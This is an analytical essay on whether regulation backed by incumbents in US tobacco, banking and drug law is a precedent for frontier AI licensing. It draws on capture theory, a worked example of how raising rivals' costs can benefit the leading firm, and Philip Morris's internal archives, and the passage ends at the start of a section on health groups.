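# Incumbent-backed regulation in tobacco, banking and pharmaceuticals as a precedent for frontier AI licensing

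## The capture objection and the three laws it cites

Frontier AI licensing is a proposal to require companies to get a government's permission before releasing, and perhaps before training, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of the companies that build such models have asked for rules of this kind. Critics usually reply that large firms have asked for regulation before, and that the rules suited them and hurt their smaller competitors. These critics accuse AI incumbents, meaning the established firms, of wanting the state to keep newcomers out.

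The capture objection can be tested against the history of three US laws: the tobacco control law of 2009, the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 and the drug amendments of 1962.

### How the objection arose

On 16 May 2023 a U.S. Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. He also proposed independent audits and safety tests that a model must pass before release. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review before wide release, like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, so the large companies at the hearing disagreed about how to regulate it.

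Altman also told the senators that a new law should not slow down smaller companies, researchers or open-source models. He suggested lighter rules below a threshold, which could be an amount of computing power or, as he preferred, a list of capabilities. Senator Cory Booker was still worried about how few companies controlled the technology.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published that July, was the fullest version of the proposal. It argued that self-regulation would not be enough for models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Of its 24 authors, four gave OpenAI as an affiliation, two gave Google DeepMind and one gave Microsoft; most of the others worked at universities, research institutes and think tanks. According to a note on the first page, being listed as an author does not mean that a person agrees with every claim or that their employer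 endorses the paper. The paper is therefore good evidence of what some staff at leading labs thought worth proposing, but weak evidence of what their companies would support in a legislature.

They proposed:

- a process for setting safety standards, with academics and consumer representatives taking part as well as AI researchers;
- registration and reporting requirements, so that regulators can see what developers are building;
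- mechanisms to make developers comply with the standards.

Licensing appears only under compliance, as the strictest of several options. A government could start with voluntary certification, or it could let a supervisory authority fine developers who break the rules. A license would go further by requiring developers to show compliance before acting. Anderljung and colleagues compared a license to deploy a model with drug regulation, under which a company can sell a drug only after proper testing. They thought a license to develop might also be needed, since thieves could steal a model before its release and companies often use their models internally first. They would have limited licensing to the highest-risk activities, and they wrote that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

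The paper's appendix makes no firm recommendation about who such a regime should cover. One option it considers is a training threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. One advantage it cites for such a threshold is that computing power is expensive, so a developer who crosses it can probably afford to comply.

Anderljung and colleagues conceded a good part of the critics' case in advance. They wrote that regulation can increase the power of incumbents even when the regulator has enough expertise, and that its designers should actively work against this. Licensing in particular, they wrote, could centralize power in the companies that hold licenses. They also expected a risk of capture, because regulators would need expertise that sits mostly inside private companies. Their suggested safeguards include subsidies for smaller developers, independent experts, powers to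 act against abuse of market dominance, and a waiting period before former regulators may work for the firms they regulated. They outline these safeguards more than they develop them, and they leave open which agency would be responsible.

### Two versions of the complaint

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, had commented on the paper before its release and published a reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), within days. He argued that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used for harm, so a developer who must guarantee safety can only keep the model itself private and sell limited access to it. People inside the company then have a much stronger tool than anyone outside, and they can use it to build the next one. Licensing makes this gap harder to close, since a newcomer would need permission to build anything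 as good as the current best model. The board that grants permission would also be an obvious target for influence. Howard would regulate risky applications rather than development.

This argument concerns effects, so it could be right even if everyone who signed the paper was sincere. It is also a forecast, and in 2023 there was no AI licensing regime to test it against.

The investor Marc Andreessen made a different argument, about motives. According to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate* (Confino, 2023), he said that big companies want "a government-protected cartel", shielded from start-ups and open-source models. He compared the campaign for AI rules with Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers welcomed because it made them rich. He cited Dodd-Frank as a precedent, saying that lawyers and lobbyists wrote much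 of it and that the same giant banks dominated afterwards. A spokesperson for his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, declined to say which AI companies he meant. The firm invests in start-ups, so Andreessen has a commercial interest too.

Licensing could discourage people from starting AI companies. In *The thing about AI I am worried about*, Gans described a cynical reading of Altman's proposal in which a young company must win a license on criteria that incumbents helped write. The risk and delay would reduce what the company could earn if its product succeeded. A person can accept this and still want regulation. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) rejects licensing as impractical and anti-competitive, but calls for technical and behavioral standards enforced by a dedicated regulator.

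The dispute was still going in August 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, and that Amodei, its chief executive, replied that the company tries to favor smaller competitors in its proposals.

### What capture means

Regulatory capture occurs when officials make or apply regulation to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. This excludes lobbying that leads to a good rule and bad rules that legislators arrived at by themselves.

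Most people who write about AI use "capture" in a narrower sense, based on the economist George Stigler's 1971 model, in which incumbents seek regulation to protect themselves from new entrants. The broader sense also covers companies that lobby to weaken or prevent a rule.

In arguments about AI, the word usually carries three separate claims:

- the incumbent backed the rule;
- the rule cost the incumbent's rivals more than it cost the incumbent;
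- the rule failed the public.

Any of these can be true without the others. A large company may back a rule because it fears a harsher one, and the costs may fall evenly across the industry. A rule that every large company fought may still cost small ones the most relative to their size, because some compliance costs are fixed. A firm with twenty employees may need the same legal advice as one with twenty thousand. A rule can also favor big firms while serving the public well. Kahn gives the example of food safety rules, which large restaurant chains probably find easier to follow than family businesses do. He thinks customers are clearly better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

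Hoskins and Labonte (2015), two analysts at the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, make a similar distinction for banking in *An Analysis of the Regulatory Burden on Small Banks*. They use "regulatory burden" for the cost of a regulation and its implementation. They reserve "unduly burdensome" for cases where the costs exceed the benefits, or where a cheaper rule would bring the same benefits. Every regulation is a burden in their sense, but a bank's compliance costs alone can't show whether the burden is undue, because that also depends on what the regulation achieves.

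Whether a rule failed the public is the hardest of the claims to judge, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 and found 14 goals for regulation across 17 interviews. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, and the other goals included innovation, privacy, competitiveness and legal certainty. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would bring weak rules or none at all, the opposite of Andreessen's fear. Seventeen interviews cannot settle which danger is greater, but they show that a charge of capture means little until the speaker says whether the rule is too strict or too lax.

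### The three laws

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA authority that the Supreme Court had denied it nine years earlier. In 1996 the FDA had claimed authority over cigarettes because they deliver nicotine, an addictive drug, and had issued a rule limiting sales and advertising to minors. Tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. It reasoned that the FDA would have to ban any product so plainly unsafe, and that Congress had never intended a ban. The FDA therefore needed a new statute. *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Burrows, 2008) describes the resulting bill as the product of long negotiations in which lawmakers tried to balance the interests of public health groups and of Philip Morris, the country's leading cigarette company. The House passed a version in 2008, but the full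 Senate did not take it up, and the Act became law in June 2009. It let the FDA regulate the manufacture, marketing and sale of tobacco products and revived the 1996 limits on selling to minors, but did not let the agency ban cigarettes outright. Products on the US market by 15 February 2007 could remain on sale under an exemption known as grandfathering, while later ones needed the FDA's authorization.

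Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act in July 2010 to stabilize the financial system and protect consumers after the financial crisis that began in 2007. The Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, restricted banks' speculative trading on their own account, and placed the largest banks under stricter standards and regular stress tests. It also required lenders to verify that a borrower can repay a mortgage before offering one, which means training staff and spending longer on each application. Regulators later wrote much of the detail in rules under the Act. Hoskins and Labonte counted 14 major rules from the banking regulators and found that 13 either exempted small banks or reduced their compliance costs. As a precedent for licensing, Dodd-Frank differs from the other two laws because banks already needed a charter to take deposits,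 and the Act mostly added duties for firms that had one.

The drug amendments of 1962, also called the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, tightened an existing approval system. Since 1938, manufacturers had had to send the FDA safety test results before selling a new drug, and approval was automatic after sixty days if the agency took no action. Senator Estes Kefauver's original concern was price. *History of Federal Regulation*, an account openly hostile to the FDA, says his bill would have made companies share new patents with competitors after three years for a royalty of about 8 percent. The bill made little progress until 1962, when doctors in many countries linked the sedative thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Thalidomide had not reached the US market because the FDA physician Frances Kelsey had held up the application. Congress then passed the bill, but dropped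 the patent-sharing and pricing terms and kept a requirement that manufacturers prove a new drug is effective as well as safe. The law also ended automatic approval and gave the FDA oversight of human trials. Although the scandal was about safety, the main new requirement was proof of efficacy, which usually takes longer and costs more to produce.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

The evidence on these laws comes in several forms, and none of them reaches all the claims inside the word "capture".

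| Evidence | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Economic models | Whether a large firm could profit from a rule that raises its own costs | Whether a particular firm did |
| Company archives and lobbying records | Which firms backed a rule, and what their managers hoped to gain | What the rule did once in force |
| Compliance-cost surveys | What firms of different sizes report spending | Whether the benefits were worth the cost |
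| Statistical comparisons | Whether small firms fared worse than they would have without the rule | Whether any incumbent intended that result |
| The record of a licensing system in operation | Who applied, who won permission and how long it took | Whether a different regulator would act in the same way |

Event studies, one kind of statistical comparison, track share prices on the days when news about a rule arrived. They show which firms investors expected to gain or lose, but investors can be wrong.

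Judging whether a rule failed the public also requires evidence about its benefits, such as smokers who quit, bank failures avoided, and useless drugs kept off the market. Much of the research on rivals' costs does not try to measure these benefits, so a study can show convincingly that a rule hurt small firms without giving a reason to repeal it.

The evidence on costs in banking also needs care. The number of US banking institutions fell from 18,083 in 1986 to 6,509 in 2014, and the smallest banks account for most of the fall. The decline was under way more than twenty years before the Dodd-Frank Act, and Hoskins and Labonte identify mergers as its largest cause. To find the Act's own effect, a researcher has to estimate how many small banks would have disappeared without it. Asking banks about their compliance costs is also difficult, because they do not track costs that are spread throughout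 their operations.

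## Economic theory: how a costly rule can profit the largest firm

A rule that raises a company's costs usually lowers its profits. The capture objection depends on the exceptions, and economists worked out the main ones between 1971 and 1987.

### Why an industry would want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves, and that it is designed and run mainly for their benefit. He accepted that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, plainly hurt the industries they cover, but he treated these as exceptions. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

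According to Stigler, an industry may want four things from the state:

- money;
- control over the entry of new competitors;
- policies that hold back substitutes or encourage complements (butter producers would like less margarine and more bread);
- price-fixing with the force of law.

An industry has to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that enters to collect it. Stigler's example was the quota system that limited US oil imports. It cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and he estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry. Refiners still preferred quotas, because cash would have drawn in new refiners. He concluded that every industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In interstate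 trucking, the number of licensed carriers had fallen for decades while freight grew, and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates still arrived each year.

Voters put up with this because each of them loses only a little. A driver would have to learn about the oil quotas before opposing them, and the saving would be too small to justify the effort. The industry has strong reason to follow the issue closely, and it can offer a political party votes and money.

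Stigler's statistical support for the theory is uneven. In the early 1930s railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks, and they responded in part by seeking state limits on truck weights. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where the average rail haul was longer, which made trucks less of a threat to railroads. His results on occupational licensing were weaker. He tried to explain when states first licensed eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

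Industries also fight new rules too often for the theory to explain how regulation begins, according to an article for the paper's fiftieth anniversary in ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. According to another ProMarket anniversary article, Stigler overclaims in his central thesis.

Stigler thought that politics gives small firms more influence than the market does, which fits badly with the complaint that big firms use rules against small ones. Under the 1959 oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Stigler called this pattern characteristic of industries with many firms. His theory is mainly about an industry keeping outsiders out. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, thinks it extends easily to large firms using regulation against small ones, but that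 version has to explain how a large firm can profit from a rule it must also obey.

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gave the explanation that most later writers use. It is an antitrust paper about how a dominant firm can harm its competitors. The familiar method is predatory pricing, in which the firm sells at a loss until a competitor gives up, for a profit that may never come. Raising a competitor's costs can pay at once, because the competitor soon produces less, and it works even if the competitor stays in business.

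Most of their examples involve private conduct, such as persuading suppliers to boycott a store, but they also mention government regulations and product standards. A mandatory standard may exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Another example, taken from the economist Oliver Williamson, is an industry-wide wage contract. The dominant firms also had to pay the higher wages, but they used more machinery and less labor than their smaller competitors, so their costs rose less.

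### A worked example

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output. Each firm has a cost of 20 per unit and chooses the output that maximizes its profit, given what the other produces. Economists call this Cournot competition.

Write x for the leader's output and y for the rival's, and c and k for their unit costs. The leader's profit is x(100 − x − y − c), which is highest when 100 − 2x − y − c = 0. The same step for the rival gives 100 − x − 2y − k = 0. Solving the two equations together gives:

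- x = (100 − 2c + k) / 3
- y = (100 − 2k + c) / 3

When both firms have a unit cost of 20, each produces about 26.7 units. The price is about 46.7, so each firm earns a margin of about 26.7 per unit and a total profit of about 711.

Now a rule raises the leader's unit cost to 25 and the rival's to 40. The leader produces 30 units and the rival 15. Total output falls from 53.3 to 45, and the price rises to 55. The leader earns 30 per unit, or 900 in total, and the rival earns 225. Compliance costs the leader 5 per unit, but the price rises by 8.3 and the leader sells more than before.

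At the leader's best output, its margin per unit equals x, so its profit is x squared. The leader therefore gains from the rule whenever x rises, which happens when k rises by more than twice as much as c. In the example, k rises by 20 and c by 5, so the leader gains. If both had risen by 5, each firm would have earned 625, less than it earned without the rule.

The factor of two applies to a market with two firms. With the same straight-line demand and n firms, the leader gains if every rival's cost rises by more than n/(n − 1) times its own. That threshold is 1.25 times with five firms and 1.1 times with eleven, so a leader with many competitors can gain even if the rule raises their costs only slightly more than its own.

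Salop and Scheffman used a different market, with one dominant firm and many small competitors that take the price as given. The dominant firm gains if the rule would raise the price by more than its own average cost, holding its output at the old level. To find that price rise, take the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) and divide it by

1 + e / ((1 − s) × f)

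where:

- e is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent;
- f is the percentage by which the small firms raise their output when the price rises by 1 percent;
- s is the dominant firm's share of the market.

If e is 0.5, f is 1 and the dominant firm has half the market, the divisor is 2, and the small firms' costs must rise by more than twice as much as its own. If it has 90 percent of the market, the divisor is 6. A near-monopolist has little to gain from burdening its few competitors, although it may still want to keep new ones out. If customers buy almost the same amount at any price, the divisor is close to 1 and nearly the whole cost increase goes into the price.

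*Effects of Cost Changes on Oligopolists' Profits* (Kimmel, 1992) finds that a cost increase affecting every firm in a Cournot market can raise profits for some firms or even all of them, depending on their market shares, the number of firms and the curvature of the demand curve. The numbers above illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of what a real rule would do.

### Fixed costs and lost customers

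Complaints about compliance often concern fixed costs, which work differently from unit costs. With both unit costs back at 20 and a flat fee of 750 per firm, two firms would each earn 711 before the fee and lose 39 after it. The market now has room for only one firm. That firm produces 40 units, sells them at 60 each and earns 1,600, or 850 after the fee. It is 139 better off than before the rule, even though the fee is the same for both firms.

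This depends on the size of the fee. Below 711, both firms can stay in the market, the price stays the same, and each firm loses the amount of the fee. Above 889, the surviving firm is worse off than it was without the rule. The example doesn't determine which firm survives, though a company with other products or more cash could probably hold out longer. Economists were late to study fixed costs like this fee. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, which grow with output.

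A rule can also drive customers away, for example by requiring health warnings or restricting advertising. If the rule that raised unit costs to 25 and 40 also reduces demand, so that the price is 90 minus total output, the leader produces 26.7 units and earns 711. That is exactly what it earned at the start, even though the rule still hurts its rival badly.

| Case | Leader's profit | Rival's profit | Price |
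|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 711 | 711 | 46.7 |
| Unit costs rise to 25 and 40 | 900 | 225 | 55 |
| Flat fee of 750 each, and the rival leaves | 850 | 0 | 60 |
| Unit costs rise to 25 and 40, and demand falls | 711 | 136 | 51.7 |

In the case with falling demand, a rule could cost small firms four times as much per unit as it cost the leader, and the leader might still have had no reason to want it. Compliance costs alone are therefore not enough to infer a firm's intentions.

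### Getting the rule passed

A profitable rule still has to get through a legislature, and the rival can lobby too. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, modeled this contest as an auction in which each side will spend up to the amount it stands to gain or lose. For simplicity, they assumed that consumers cannot organize at all.

In the worked example, the higher unit costs raise the leader's profit by 189 and cut the rival's by 486, so the rival would outbid the leader and the rule would fail. More generally, if the side with more at stake wins, a rule passes only when it raises the industry's total profit. Here the total falls from 1,422 to 1,125. The leader could still win if it had captured the regulator outright, or if its opponents were many small firms that each hoped the others would pay for the lobbying.

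A dominant firm can avoid much of this fight by targeting potential entrants instead of existing competitors. Existing competitors will spend heavily to protect the income from factories and staff they have already paid for, while a potential entrant has less to lose. An entrant's output would push the price down just as much as an existing firm's, so Salop and colleagues call blocking entrants a "better buy" than constraining existing firms. This brings the theory back to Stigler's control of entry. It also suggests that a self-interested proposal would be hard on new products or firms and easy on those already in the market, as grandfathering is.

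Incumbents can also find allies. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) recounts that he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations, in 1976, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

His explanation uses the same Baptists and bootleggers that Andreessen mentioned, but his example is laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Both groups support these laws. The bootleggers benefit because their legal competitors are shut for a day, and the Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason to vote for the laws. The two groups don't need to meet, and the Baptists can be entirely sincere.

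The details of a rule usually matter more to the bootleggers than its principle. They support a ban on Sunday sales but would not support one on Sunday drinking. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) lists clues to such a coalition, including grandfather clauses, stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, and rules that require a particular technology instead of a result. The 1977 Clean Air Act has two of these features. It required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, which clean the exhaust, even if the plant burned low-sulfur coal. High-sulfur coal producers and most environmental groups welcomed the requirement.

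He also cites a case close to the worked example, from a *Wall Street Journal* report on the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with rules protecting the bird. The same protection closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging, and lumber prices soared. Weyerhaeuser's quarterly earnings rose 81 percent from a year earlier, to $86.6 million.

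The owl case is good evidence that a costly rule can profit a firm that obeys it, but weaker evidence that the firm brought about the rule, because the restrictions followed a series of court decisions and regulatory actions. Yandle writes that bootleggers and Baptists seem to be "everywhere" once someone has explained the theory. That is a reason for caution, because almost any rule benefits somebody, so a search for beneficiaries will nearly always find one.

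The economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas named the harsher version of the idea in a 1987 paper, *Predation through Regulation*, on US workplace safety and environmental rules. They separated a rule's direct cost to a firm from its indirect effect, the advantage the firm gains if its competitors suffer more. Competitors may suffer more because compliance costs them more or because inspectors are stricter with them. The worked example leaves out uneven enforcement, which can make a law that treats all firms alike on paper favor some of them in practice.

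### What one should observe

If a rule works by raising rivals' costs, the theory predicts several things that researchers can check:

- The industry splits over the rule, as cigarette makers did over the 2009 tobacco law.
- Support comes from the firm best placed to comply, which need not be the largest.
- Fewer new firms enter the market once the rule is in force.
- The leader's market share grows, or its share price rises when the rule becomes more likely.

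Each of these signs can mislead. Established firms may stay united if the rule falls mainly on newcomers. Entry may fall because demand is weak or the technology has become more expensive. Market share may not track profit, since Salop and colleagues show that a rule can reduce a group's output and still increase its profits. Share prices reflect expected profit more directly, but they also respond to other news.

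It can be hard to tell whether a rule has benefited large firms. Two studies disagree about the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits on textile workers' exposure to cotton dust, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1981. Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick reported in 1982 that larger cotton firms had benefited. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, examined share prices around the main events and found no advantage for larger firms. No single event moved prices significantly, but their best estimate for the events taken together was that cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value.

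A company can oppose a rule, lose, and later defend it, so its later support is weak evidence of who originally wanted the rule. Carpenter quotes the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who wrote in 1992 that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the cotton dust standard once they complied with it. By then they had spent the money, and the same expense made it harder for new firms to enter the industry.

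The predictions would not establish a motive even if they all came true, since a firm that expects to gain from a rule may also believe in it. An advantage for large firms would not prove that they had influenced the regulator either, since Carpenter shows that a neutral agency may approve their products faster simply because it knows the firms better. The theory is more useful for ruling out an explanation. Salop and colleagues argue that the wish for higher profits does not explain a rule that could not plausibly have raised competitors' costs and the leader's profits.

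The theory also cannot show whether a rule was worth having, since, as Salop and colleagues point out, the same rule can benefit both consumers and some producers. In the worked example, higher unit costs leave consumers about 410 worse off through higher prices and lower output. The rival loses 486 and the leader gains 189, so the net loss is about 707. The model does not include the harm that the rule prevents. If that harm is worth 1,000, the rule is worth having, even though the leader still gains 189.

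## Company archives and lobbying records: who backed the rules, and why

The tobacco industry has left by far the best record of who backed a rule and what they hoped to gain. Lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, which anyone can search online through the University of California, San Francisco. No comparable archive covers the campaigns by banks over Dodd-Frank or by drug makers over the 1962 amendments.

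### Philip Morris changes sides

Philip Morris was one of the five cigarette makers that sued over the FDA's 1996 rule. A federal district court accepted the agency's authority in April 1997, but an appeals court rejected it in August 1998. Philip Morris changed its position in February 2000, a month before the Supreme Court's ruling. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009), a law student's article in the *Administrative Law Review*, cites an internal draft of 23 February 2000 that supported "sensible regulation". Six days later *The New York Times* reported that the company was open to some government regulation. Philip Morris had won in the appeals court and was about to win in the Supreme Court, so a defeat in court can't explain the change.

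The major cigarette companies, including some that later fought the 2009 law giving the FDA authority over tobacco, had once been willing to accept a federal regulator in exchange for protection from lawsuits. In June 1997 they agreed with a group of state attorneys general on a national settlement that would have given the FDA limited authority over tobacco. According to the Congressional Research Service, the companies would have paid $368.5 billion over the first 25 years. In return, the settlement would have ended the states' lawsuits and all pending class actions, and the FDA would have had to wait 12 years before proposing to eliminate nicotine. Congress had to approve the deal, and the bill to carry it out failed in June 1998.

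In 1998 Mark Berlind, a lawyer at Philip Morris, wrote a paper recommending that the company campaign for regulation. The anti-tobacco writer Anne Landman describes this as a way to maintain the status quo. The status quo Berlind wanted to keep was the principle that adults may accept the risks of smoking, and the passages she quotes don't mention the company's market share. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* describes a 1999 presentation that suggested working with regulators on open scientific questions, such as how to measure harm reduction. The company was still fighting the FDA in court at the time.

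### What the company hoped to gain

The main study of these files is *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), by the UCSF researchers McDaniel and Malone. In the summer of 2004, they searched the library for Philip Morris documents dated from October 1998, when the company began to discuss a new policy on regulation. They started with the terms "FDA", "regulatory strategy" and "societal alignment", then added terms from the documents they found, such as staff names. The search produced more than 18,000 documents, of which about 3,000 were relevant, most of them from 2000 and 2001. The researchers arranged the relevant documents by date and built a case study from them.

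"Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco" concludes that the company wanted regulation mainly to repair its reputation. In 1997 and 1998 its own polls found that 45 to 49 percent of Americans viewed it unfavorably, and its managers believed that this hurt the share price, political influence and staff morale. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, the head of corporate affairs, presented government regulation to the board of directors as part of a plan called Societal Alignment, which would end the company's isolation and make people see it as a normal, legitimate business. A company poll that month found that 50 percent of adults had an unfavorable image of Philip Morris, but only 35 percent did once they knew it supported FDA regulation.

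Managers also thought some kind of regulation was inevitable. They expected a better law from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a future Democratic one, and preferred to act before a harsher bill appeared. This motive is consistent with the company preferring no new law at all.

Philip Morris also wanted relief from lawsuits. McDaniel and Malone argue that a reputation for responsibility could help the company with jurors and legislators. When the US Department of Justice sued the industry for racketeering, Philip Morris cited its support for the FDA as proof that it had changed.

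Philip Morris's public explanation, that regulation would make its business more predictable, deserves less weight. Before settling on this message, the company paid for 12 focus groups, which found business reasons more believable than moral ones. Predictability may still have been a real motive, but the campaign emphasized it partly because of market research.

Philip Morris also hid some of its lobbying. In June 2001 Parrish told *The Washington Post* that the company had significant problems with a bill by Representative Tom Davis and did not back it. Meanwhile, the company's public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points, a letter to colleagues and an opinion article for Davis to use to promote the bill.

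### Project Sunrise

The campaign for an FDA law fitted an older plan, Project Sunrise, which Philip Morris began in 1995 and meant to run until 2006. Its purpose was to keep both smoking and the company socially acceptable. According to *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009), the company also hoped to protect its political influence, recruit good staff and keep its customers.

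One part of the plan, called Fair Play, targeted the anti-smoking movement. The planners wanted to build relationships with groups they considered moderate, mainly through work on youth smoking, and to present the others as extremists who wanted prohibition. They thought they would benefit either way, because the company could advertise a partnership if a group accepted and question the group's motives if it refused.

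In 2003 Philip Morris reportedly negotiated terms for an FDA bill with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading anti-smoking group. This looks like an example of Fair Play, but the connection is a guess, because the latest known documents that mention Project Sunrise date from 2000.

### The terms it insisted on

Philip Morris's law firm wrote several drafts of model legislation, and in March 2001 the company published a white paper with its principles. Some of its demands appeared only in internal papers. In early 2000 its chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, learned that a draft Senate bill would repeal part of a 1965 law on cigarette labels. Courts had interpreted that part as blocking some claims for damages under state law. Scruggs told Senate staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill any bill that repealed it.

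The 2009 Act gave the company only some of what it asked for. The table compares the demands McDaniel and Malone found with the provisions described by Glantz and colleagues and in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009).

| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted around 2001 | The 2009 law |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | No power to ban cigarettes | No power to ban cigarettes |
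| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it | The FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
| Taste | No changes that make cigarettes unpalatable | No such limit on the FDA |
| Warnings | Text only, on 25 percent of the pack | Large graphic warnings on the front and back |
| "Light" and similar terms | Continued use | Not allowed without FDA approval |
| Reduced-risk products | Judged by the benefit to the individual smoker | Judged by the effect on the whole population |
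| State powers | Keep the 1965 limits | States may restrict marketing, but not set product standards |

The company kept the terms that secured the survival of its product and lost most of the others, but it still supported the law. McDaniel and Malone could not explain why it gave up some of its earlier positions, because the library held only 115 Philip Morris documents from 2003 and none from 2004, when the compromise took shape. They suspected that the company backed the 2004 bill because it knew the bill would fail. But Philip Morris was still lobbying for the legislation in May 2009, when it was close to passing, which counts against this explanation.

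The law banned flavors such as strawberry and chocolate in cigarettes but exempted menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of a US market worth about $70 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, many people saw the exemption as a concession to win Philip Morris's support. It also helped Lorillard, which opposed the bill and owned Newport, the leading menthol brand.

### How much of the archive concerns rivals

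Very little of the evidence in McDaniel and Malone's study is about competitors' costs. Other cigarette companies appear mainly as useful opponents. Philip Morris called them obstructionists in a briefing document, but privately recognized that their opposition made it look more reasonable. One of its lawyers told a member of Congress that it was good for the other companies to object, because then nobody would think the effort was "pro-tobacco".

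UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005) summarizes Malone as saying that the company planned to set itself apart from other cigarette makers. This aim is competitive, but it concerns reputation, and a company can look better than its rivals without making them spend more.

The lack of any mention of rivals' costs is weak evidence that nobody thought about them. McDaniel and Malone searched for papers on regulation and image, so plans about market share may be in files they had no reason to open. The company's managers also knew, at least from 1998, that outsiders might read their documents, and a careful lawyer would avoid putting a plan to use the law against competitors in writing.

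### The split in the industry

Philip Morris had about 51 percent of the US cigarette market in 2009, and its nearest competitor, Reynolds American, had about 28 percent (Higgins, 2009, *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris*). Reynolds and Lorillard both opposed the bill. A Reynolds spokesman told Oneindia (2007) that the company was against legislation that gave any manufacturer an unfair advantage. In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, the same spokesman called the bill the most anti-competitive that Congress had passed in decades.

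The complaint was mostly about advertising. Maura Payne, also of Reynolds, told Higgins that if companies can't communicate with customers, existing trends will probably continue. That would suit Philip Morris, whose Marlboro was the best-known brand. Payne also expected the approval requirement to make it much harder to introduce new products, including less harmful ones. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, denied that the bill would favor any particular company. A spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids conceded that it might, but thought that shrinking the tobacco market mattered more than who held the largest share.

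The Congressional Research Service reports that Reynolds and Lorillard would both have accepted some additional rules, and that Lorillard feared an eventual ban on conventional cigarettes. Competition was therefore not their only objection, although the Service thought it was probably the central one for Reynolds.

After the law passed, Reynolds and Lorillard sued to stop parts of it. They were among six plaintiffs in *Commonwealth Brands, Inc. v. United States of America* (2009), along with smaller tobacco companies and a discount tobacco retailer. Altria did not join the case, according to Claims Journal's *Reynolds, Others Sue to Stop Parts of U.S. Tobacco Law* (2009).

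A split like this between the market leader, Philip Morris, and its biggest competitors is one thing we would expect if a rule raises rivals' costs. Paying for years of lobbying and a lawsuit is also better evidence of real fear than a press statement. But this is evidence of how Reynolds and Lorillard expected the rule to affect them, and it doesn't show what Philip Morris intended. Because Reynolds and Lorillard were also large, established companies, the split is almost no evidence of what a new company would have wanted.

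Barker gives two reasons to doubt that the advantage was large. Less advertising would probably shrink the whole cigarette market, so Philip Morris could gain market share and still sell less. The companies' 1998 settlement with the states had already closed off most forms of advertising. He adds that in a 2002 interview, one competitor's lobbyist could not make sense of Philip Morris's strategy and called its positions "nuts". If Philip Morris had obviously stood to gain at its rivals' expense, that lobbyist should have been among the first to see it.

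### The health groups

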